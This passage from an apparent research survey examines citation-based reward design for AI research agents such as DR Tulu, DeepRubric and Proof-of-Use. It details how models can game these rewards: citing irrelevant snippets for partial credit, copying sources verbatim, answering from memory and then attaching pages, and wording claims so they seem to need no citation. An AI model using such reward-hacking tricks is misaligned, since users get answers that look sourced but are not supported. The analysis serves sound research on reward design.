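This version of precision is more lenient than the usual one. The judge reads a claim's snippets together, so an irrelevant snippet doesn't lower the score if another snippet supports the claim, whereas it would under Liu's definition.

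### What remains when nothing is supported

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adopted the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for another agent based on Qwen3-8B, but replaced V with a broader score for "format":

format = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

In this formula, v is the share of identifiers that are valid, and m is the share of cited claims with enough text to be meaningful, which means at least four words and 18 characters. The spacing score, d, is higher when citations are spread widely and evenly through the answer. The quantity score, n, is the number of distinct valid citations divided by six, up to a maximum of 1. None of these four values depends on the content of the cited snippets.

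Suppose an answer about Mont Blanc makes six factual claims, all of which need a citation. The model cites a different retrieved snippet for each and spaces the citations evenly, but none of the snippets supports its claim. Every f is then 0, while V and the format score are both 1, so either formula gives

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

The unsupported answer keeps 40% of the maximum citation reward. The table compares it with other six-claim answers. Its ranges depend on the spacing score for a single citation.

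| Answer | DR Tulu | DeepRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Six citations, all supportive | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six citations, none supportive | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One unsupportive citation, five uncited claims that need one | 0.40 | 0.29–0.33 |
| No citations, six claims that need one | 0 | 0 |
| Six invented identifiers | 0 | 0 |
| One supportive citation, five claims that the judge thinks need none | 1.00 | 0.89–0.93 |

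Both formulas usefully discourage invented identifiers, but they also reward an answer with only irrelevant links more than an answer with no links. Under DR Tulu's formula, one irrelevant link earns the whole 0.4. DeepRubric's formula adds reward for more links, up to six, and for spreading them out, so it partly rewards displaying links whether or not they support the answer.

The citation reward is also a small part of the total. In DeepRubric, content counts for 0.5 of the total reward, citations and general layout for 0.2 each, and the number of searches for 0.1. To score content, a judge marks the report from 0 to 4 on each item of a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Losing all support lowers the total by 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, which a model could make up by scoring about one point higher on every rubric item. The rubric judge checks the report's facts but not their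 citations, so a correct fact from memory can score well with an irrelevant link beside it.

A developer could remove the reward for irrelevant links by multiplying the two parts of the citation score instead of adding them. The answer with six unsupportive citations would then score 0. However, a bad citation that the judge caught would still score no lower than a missing one. If the judge mistook one bad citation in ten for full support, roughly HallOumi's error rate in the medical audit, adding a bad citation would earn the claim 0.1 on average instead of 0.

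Huang's scheme handles such errors better. Adding a bad citation changes a sentence's score from −0.2 to −0.4 if the program catches it, and to +0.4 if the program misses it. Adding bad citations therefore raises the average score only if the program misses more than a quarter of them.

### Citation quality during training

Citations improved in both projects despite these loopholes. The table shows results on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. Zhu and colleagues report some of these results for earlier versions of DR Tulu.

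| | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu after 1,000 steps | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| DR Tulu after 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| DR Tulu after 4,000 steps | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| DeepRubric before reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric after 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 |

DR Tulu was trained with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from quirks of the training judge.

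DR Tulu's later results suggest that citation quality may need continued reward. Shao and colleagues turned off the citation reward after step 650 because it had levelled off and was slowing down training. They turned it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because citation quality was dropping. In the table, recall falls by 4.5 points between step 1,000 and the end, though some of this could be noise because the benchmark has only 100 questions.

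They also trained two copies from step 650 to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without it, and they conclude that DR Tulu's rubric reward was responsible for most of the improvement. That conclusion is reasonable for overall quality, but these benchmarks mostly measure things other than citations, and 650 steps may have been too few for citation quality to drop without the reward.

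DR Tulu's rubrics also offer some defence against gaming. During training, a language model compares eight answers to the same question and writes new criteria that separate the good ones from the bad. Shao and colleagues give the example of a model copying retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision, which a new criterion could penalise. They don't report how often this happened. Bing Chat had high citation precision but low usefulness in 2023, which shows why a developer might want to prevent such copying.

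This defence works only while some of the answers don't use the trick. The system drops a new criterion when all the answers get the same score on it, so if all eight answers copied their sources, it would drop a criterion against copying. Keeping that criterion wouldn't help, because the training method rewards each answer relative to the others.

### Rewarding dependence on evidence

A model rewarded for supported answers can earn the reward by answering from memory and then finding a matching page. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to reward a model for using what it finds. They use the term "tool-call hacking" for when a model earns a high reward by making well-formed searches and giving correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the search results.

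Researchers retrained DeepResearcher, an existing type of agent, with additional search tools and rewarded it only for format and correct answers. Web searches made up 94.6% of its tool calls, and opening pages made up only 3.2%. Its tool use had collapsed almost entirely to searching, but an agent can rely on one tool and still use the results.

In a simpler and more revealing test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher continued as if the result contained the information it had searched for, while the agent trained with Proof-of-Use marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues report seeing this contrast consistently, but they give one example and no rate.

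In Proof-of-Use, the model must begin its reasoning after each search by stating whether the results were helpful and listing the identifiers of those it will use. A step earns +1 if the statement has the right format, the identifiers exist, and the two parts agree, meaning that a "yes" comes with at least one identifier and a "no" with none. Otherwise it earns −1. This reward doesn't measure support, so a model that always said "yes" and listed every result would earn +1 at every step.

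The next reward tests whether the model changes its judgement when the evidence changes. In each attempt at a question, the program picks one step with a valid citation statement. If the model said "yes", the program replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic. If q is the probability the model gave to "yes" before the change and q′ the probability afterwards, then

reward = q − q′

A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7, and no change gives a reward of 0. If the model said "no", the program replaces one of the results with text that another language model wrote to look relevant, and the reward is q′ − q.

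The idea resembles Wallat's test with pasted phrases, but the model can earn this reward just by recognising the topic, since the replacement text in the "yes" case is about an unrelated subject. In the "no" case, the planted text doesn't have to be true, so the model earns more for rating invented evidence as helpful. The reward also measures only the model's verdict on the evidence, so a model could change its verdict and still write its answer from memory.

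A final reward covers the answer itself. It combines a judge's score for how well the cited evidence supports the answer with a score for whether the answer is correct:

answer reward = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

The weight α shrinks as the model gets more answers right, so support counts less as training goes on. The total reward is the average of the step reward, the altered-evidence reward and the answer reward.

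On seven sets of questions, an LLM judge marked an average of 67.4% of the Proof-of-Use agent's answers correct, compared with 60.2% for DeepResearcher with the same tools. On a set of biomedical questions, adding an irrelevant tool lowered the Proof-of-Use agent's score by 1.7 points, from 45.6 to 43.9, compared with a drop of 7.1 points, from 38.9 to 31.8, for a version of DeepResearcher with fewer tools.

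The rewards may not explain the whole difference, because the Proof-of-Use agent started by imitating examples from GPT-5. But imitation alone wasn't enough, since a version without reinforcement learning averaged only 41.9%.

Ma and colleagues also varied the rewards. Altering the evidence at two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result. Keeping the mix of support and correctness in the reward fixed slowed learning and lowered the final score. When they removed the reward for support in the final answer, training became unstable and often collapsed. All these results are about answer correctness, so they don't show whether the agent's citations supported its claims.

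### Claims that fit the reward

Rewards for support apply to the words that a model marks as cited, so a model can make those words easier to support. One of DR Tulu's published answers shows what this could look like. The question was how a particular variant of the gene CACNA1A causes disease, and the answer's conclusion was that the variant most likely has a toxic gain-of-function effect. The first citation after this conclusion covers only a much simpler statement, that the ClinVar database classifies the variant as pathogenic. A judge could find full support for that statement without learning whether the source backs the conclusion.

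A single example can't show that the reward caused this, and the answer includes a statement that direct laboratory evidence is lacking. But the example shows why a high share of supported citations doesn't guarantee support for the main conclusion.

A model can also word a claim so that it seems to need no citation. DeepRubric's instructions don't require citations for introductions, transitions, restatements of the question or summaries of claims that already have citations. "Water therefore boils at a much lower temperature on the summit" is a factual claim, but a judge might treat it as a summary. It would then get an f of 1 with no citation, while a precise claim with partial support would get 0.67. The rubric limits this tactic, since 58.4% of its criteria concern specific facts that a vague answer would miss.

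Lenient instructions can also make it easier for a statement to count as supported. DeepRubric's judge may call a statement fully supported if the snippet supports "most information" in it. Suppose a model writes that the imaginary bridge is 410 metres long, has two railway tracks and was repainted in 2018, and the source confirms the first two facts but dates the repainting to 2019. The definition of partial support also fits this statement, so the judge could reasonably give it either label. A snippet counts as relevant even if it supports only some key points. Under an even looser prompt for evaluating DR Tulu, the judge should accept a source as support when only its title is available and the title suggests that the source is probably relevant.

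Zhu and colleagues tested how well judges notice false facts, though their test concerned the rubric reward. They took 750 reports and changed three to five facts in each, such as names and dates, to plausible errors. The judge failed to score the original above the altered version in 46 cases (6.1%) when its criteria were based on collected evidence, and in 99 cases (13.2%) when they were written from the question and a search. Researchers could test a citation reward in the same way by keeping the report unchanged and swapping its snippets for others on the same topic.

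### Faithful citations of poor sources

A model can also pass these checks honestly and still give poor evidence, because it gets full marks for faithfully citing an unreliable blog or a page written by another language model.

The reward may even favour poor pages. A careful article might say that the boiling point of water on Mont Blanc depends on the weather and give a range, while a page written to attract search traffic might state a single figure in one short sentence. An answer is easier to match to the second page. None of these teams tested whether training shifted their model towards such pages.

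DeepRubric's agent had little chance to learn to avoid them. During training it searched only Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, but in the tests it searched the live web.

A rubric could score the quality of the evidence. To evaluate DR Tulu on genetics questions, Shao and colleagues had a judge check whether the cited statements contained the kind of evidence the question asked for, such as laboratory tests on patients' cells. This works when an expert can specify in advance what counts as good evidence, but it would be harder for everyday questions.

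### Accuracy and approval

Models trained with these rewards generally didn't become less accurate. Huang's model kept or improved its correctness, and an early version of DR Tulu gained an average of 3.3 points on short factual questions, even though its reinforcement learning used only questions that needed long answers. But both projects also rewarded the content of answers, so the gains don't show that checking citations makes answers more accurate. DR Tulu scored 2.0 points lower on health questions and 0.7 points higher on general research with the citation reward than without it. Each version was trained only once, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

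There is less evidence about whether people prefer the resulting answers. Raters preferred GopherCite's best answers to human ones 49.5% of the time on factual questions and 42.9% of the time on explanations, where the human answers were top-rated Reddit answers with links. Menick and colleagues note that these choices often depended on an answer's structure. Declining to answer could also make raters less likely to choose GopherCite, even though it raised the quality of the answers GopherCite did give.

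The main results for the later systems come from automatic scoring, which can't show how people would vote. Shao and colleagues released their data, code and models, so another team could train DR Tulu with and without the citation reward and ask people which version's answers they prefer. If people preferred the less well-supported answers, a developer who trained on both votes and support would have to decide how much approval to give up for better support.
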